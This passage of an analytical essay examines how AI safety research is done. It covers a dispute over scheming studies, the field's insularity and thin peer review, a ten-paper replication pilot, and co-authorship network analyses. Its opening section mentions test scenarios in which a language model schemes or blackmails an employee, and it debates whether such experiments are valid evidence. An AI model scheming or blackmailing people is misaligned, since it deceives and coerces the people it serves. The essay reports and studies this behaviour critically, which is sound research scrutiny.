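The researcher who had worked on four of the cited papers welcomed the critique and agreed with much of it. In a reply, the researcher accepted that claims about how often models misbehave need controls and repeatable measurements, and that one of the four papers could have defined its central term better.

But the researcher thought the right standard depends on an experiment's purpose. Controls are essential for estimating how likely a model is to misbehave, because almost any model will misbehave if the instructions push it hard enough. They matter less for testing a claim that a model always follows its rules, since one counterexample refutes it. By that standard, an invented scenario in which a model blackmails an employee can be informative even if nothing like it would happen in an ordinary office.

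The sharpest disagreement was over language. Summerfield and colleagues objected to phrases such as "models understand that they are scheming", because a model can play many roles, as an actor can, and a role reveals little about the actor. The researcher replied that role-playing was a reason to use such language, because if a model plays a character with beliefs and aims, we can describe them, and the character users nearly always meet is the helpful assistant. Another commenter pointed out that we can't define deception without mentioning beliefs, though it is hard to test experimentally whether a model has them.

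Someone who learned the word "scheming" on a course has also learned one side of this dispute, perhaps without noticing that there was another.

The reply answered each of the four criticisms of method but did not address the charge of groupthink. It is hard to see how one person could have refuted that charge, since colleagues may agree because of groupthink or because they have seen the same results. But in the reply, a prominent member of the group publicly conceded several points to its critics, which is more than we would expect from a group that had stopped listening to criticism.

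### Work outside the universities

Summerfield and colleagues noted that, as far as they could tell, none of the main studies offered as evidence of scheming had been formally peer reviewed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* helps to explain why. Universities can't afford the computing power to train the most advanced models, so much of the research takes place in companies and nonprofits. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time in such a fast-moving field. Many researchers therefore post their results as preprints or on LessWrong.

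In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked AI safety researchers why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. Some said they were too busy, some said they didn't know how to write such papers, and others said everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Researchers in this last group will seldom meet a reader who rejects the assumptions behind their projects.

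Separation can also affect who gets a job. Alex Altair, who had recently chosen people for a new research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. This is sensible for a small team with little time, but if many teams do it, entrants who have spent a year among the people who hire will have an advantage over equally able entrants who haven't, and people the field has already influenced will be more likely to stay in it.

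The clearest problem in Transformer's account is a complaint from researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle language. They said newcomers to interpretability ignored the field's conferences and so reinvented its methods. A reading list that left out the older work would lead many people to make this mistake at once. Student interest and available funding have also drawn some university researchers from natural language processing into interpretability.

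Coefficient Giving has committed more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article acknowledges. Any influence from this funding would probably have made the article gentler, so its criticism of the field is more believable than praise would have been. The funding might still have affected which criticisms seemed worth making. Most of the people quoted by name worked in or close to AI safety, so the article partly reflects insiders' views.

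Transformer also quoted the passage about overlapping authors and groupthink, and mentioned that a Vox reporter had covered the same paper. As with Nadia's forecast, the warning was one judgment that two people repeated, but a reader who saw it in all three places might conclude that three critics had noticed the problem separately.

### Ten papers and no independent checks

Replication can be a stronger test than peer review because someone else has to get the same result. For a pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers for signs of replication. Four were about RLHF, three about safety testing, two about interpretability and one about robustness (how well a model copes with unusual or hostile inputs).

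| What Navaie looked for | Papers out of 10 | 95% interval for the wider literature |
|---|---|---|
| An independent check of the central claim | 0 | 0–28% |
| Results for the worst case or a deliberate attack | 4 | 17–69% |
| Adequate openness about data and methods | 1 | 2–40% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 2–40% |
| A substantial discussion of limitations | 9 | 60–98% |

Navaie concluded that independent checks, such as replications, outside audits or attempts by another team to break the result, can't be common in alignment research. Ten papers are too few to support a much stronger conclusion. A random sample of ten would contain no paper that cited an independent check about 6% of the time if a quarter of all alignment papers cited one, and about 35% of the time if a tenth did.

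The interval also accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes in reading the papers. Navaie coded all ten alone, and a second coder might have counted something he missed. He was also proposing a code of conduct that would be more necessary if the answer was zero. He reported the pilot as preliminary and is working on a larger study of at least 30 papers with a second coder.

A paper that announces a new finding can rarely cite a replication of it, because nobody else has had a chance to attempt one. The low count may therefore partly reflect timing, which a bigger sample wouldn't fix. It would be more informative to search for later attempts to replicate three-year-old papers, then do the same for ordinary machine learning papers of the same age.

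The one high score was for discussing limitations, which nine of the ten papers did seriously. This is relevant to the complaint about overconfidence. Navaie acknowledged that the standard was low, but a field dominated by groupthink might not have met it.

### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of the separation between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers that appeared at 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Using keywords and then a language model, they picked out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, which studies harms such as bias and unfair treatment. They then built a network linking any two authors who had written a paper together.

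In this network, 83.1% of links joined authors from the same group. The share was 73.5% among links involving a safety author and 68.2% among links involving an ethics author. The overall share is higher than both because links between the groups are counted in each group's share but only once in the total.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what they would be if the boundary made no difference. The first figure in the right-hand column below is calculated from the published percentages. The other two come from Roytburg and Miller, who randomly reassigned the "safety" and "ethics" labels and measured the network again.

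| Measure | Actual network | If labels made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Links that stay within a group | 83.1% | About 51% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected by five links or fewer | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest routes between the groups that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |

The first row suggests a real divide. Roytburg and Miller took the 58% in the third row as a sign that contact between the fields depends on a few people, but the figure was nearly as high with random labels, so it is much weaker evidence than it looks. A few prolific authors connect most of this network, however it is divided.

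By the same calculation, ethics authors kept to their own group at least as much as safety authors did. If authors had ignored the boundary between the groups, about 38% of the links involving a safety author would have been between two safety authors, compared with 29% for ethics. The actual figures were about 35 and 39 points higher, respectively.

Even the first row probably overstates the divide, because the links and the labels come from the same papers. For example, two people might have only two papers in the sample, both written together and both about reward hacking. Those papers make them safety authors and also link them to each other, so the pair counts as evidence that safety authors tend to work together. If the papers had been about bias, the pair would have counted equally as evidence that ethics authors work together. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this. A better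 method would label people by the work they did without each other.

The network also leaves out most beginners. Roytburg and Miller dropped everyone with only one paper in the sample, which removed 78% of the authors, and they didn't count preprints or forum posts. A MATS fellow whose first result went up on LessWrong wouldn't appear. Of the authors who remained, 51% had used both safety and ethics terms in their papers, which suggests that they had at least heard of the other field's concerns.

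Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, mapped topics rather than people, comparing the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already happened, and the safety papers more with risks from what AI systems might become able to do. But the two groups overlapped considerably on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

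Some of the difference may come from how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the papers. They took the ethics papers from two academic conferences, and most of the safety papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. Company researchers, whatever their field, may write about future capabilities partly because they work on new models. The map also can't show who talks to whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh said that studying the communities themselves would need a different kind of research.

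Any such map depends on which research counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on this and argued that the field should include all research aimed at preventing harm from AI. Under that definition, work on bias and privacy is AI safety, so the division Roytburg and Miller measured is within one field.

*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting, maps collaborations in AI safety. In that map, researchers with mixed credentials link universities to for-profit companies. The field may therefore be quite well connected across types of employer but poorly connected to AI ethics.

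### Whether close ties mean uniform judgment

Small specialities usually have dense networks because there are few people to work with. Transformer itself observed that a close social circle is unsurprising in a field that was so small for so long, and that academics in other subjects often marry one another too. People with close ties can also disagree sharply, as the leaders did in their risk estimates at the 2026 summit.

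The choice of baseline matters even in studies of much larger groups. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) compared collaborations across computer science with random mixing, allowing for differences in how many co-authors people have. White, East Asian and Indian researchers each worked with members of their own group more than expected. But the analysis didn't confirm some earlier findings that men prefer to work with men, possibly because those studies hadn't allowed for the structure of the network.

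A researcher would need a comparison field of similar size and age to tell whether AI safety is unusually closed. Research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, might be suitable because it is also small and controversial, and nobody has yet observed the outcomes its researchers argue about most. A second comparison, with a small field that gets quick feedback, such as a branch of cryptography, would help show whether small size or lack of feedback makes a field closed.

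The researcher would then have to ask people what they believe, because co-authorship doesn't show it. Suppose two randomly chosen AI safety researchers differ by an average of 20 percentage points in their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, while co-authors differ by 12. If geoengineering researchers show the same pattern in their estimates of the chance that their technology would do more harm than good, close ties are linked to similar views no more strongly in AI safety than in geoengineering.

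Even a larger gap in AI safety wouldn't show that working together caused it. If the co-authors had already been only 13 points apart before their first joint paper, how people choose collaborators would account for 7 of the 8 points, and what happened afterwards would account for at most 1.
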